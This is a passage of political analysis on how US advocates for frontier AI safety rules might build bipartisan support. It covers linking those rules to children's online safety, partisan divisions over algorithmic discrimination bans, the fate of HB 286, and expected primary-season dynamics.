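Whether it helps to link a frontier rule to another cause probably depends on the cause. Children's safety has support in both parties, but a ban on algorithmic discrimination has already divided legislators by party, as in Colorado. Leicht also worries that safety advocates who back every AI law will seem to favour regulation of any kind, which would make it harder for Republicans to work with them.

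Keeping safety separate doesn't reliably prevent this, because a president or party leader can take a position on a technical bill too. Linking it to a popular cause doesn't always help either, since the child protection plan in HB 286 didn't save the bill from White House opposition.

Safety groups can choose different partners in each party. Axios reports that Public First Action ran advertisements in Tennessee supporting Blackburn's bill on children's online safety. Working with both parties might keep support for frontier rules from concentrating in one of them, but it may get harder from late 2027. Leicht expects critics of technology in the Republican primaries to attack Vice President JD Vance over the administration's record, while Democrats on the left attack moderates such as Newsom. Candidates will find it easier to stand out on jobs or data centres than on how developers test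 their models.
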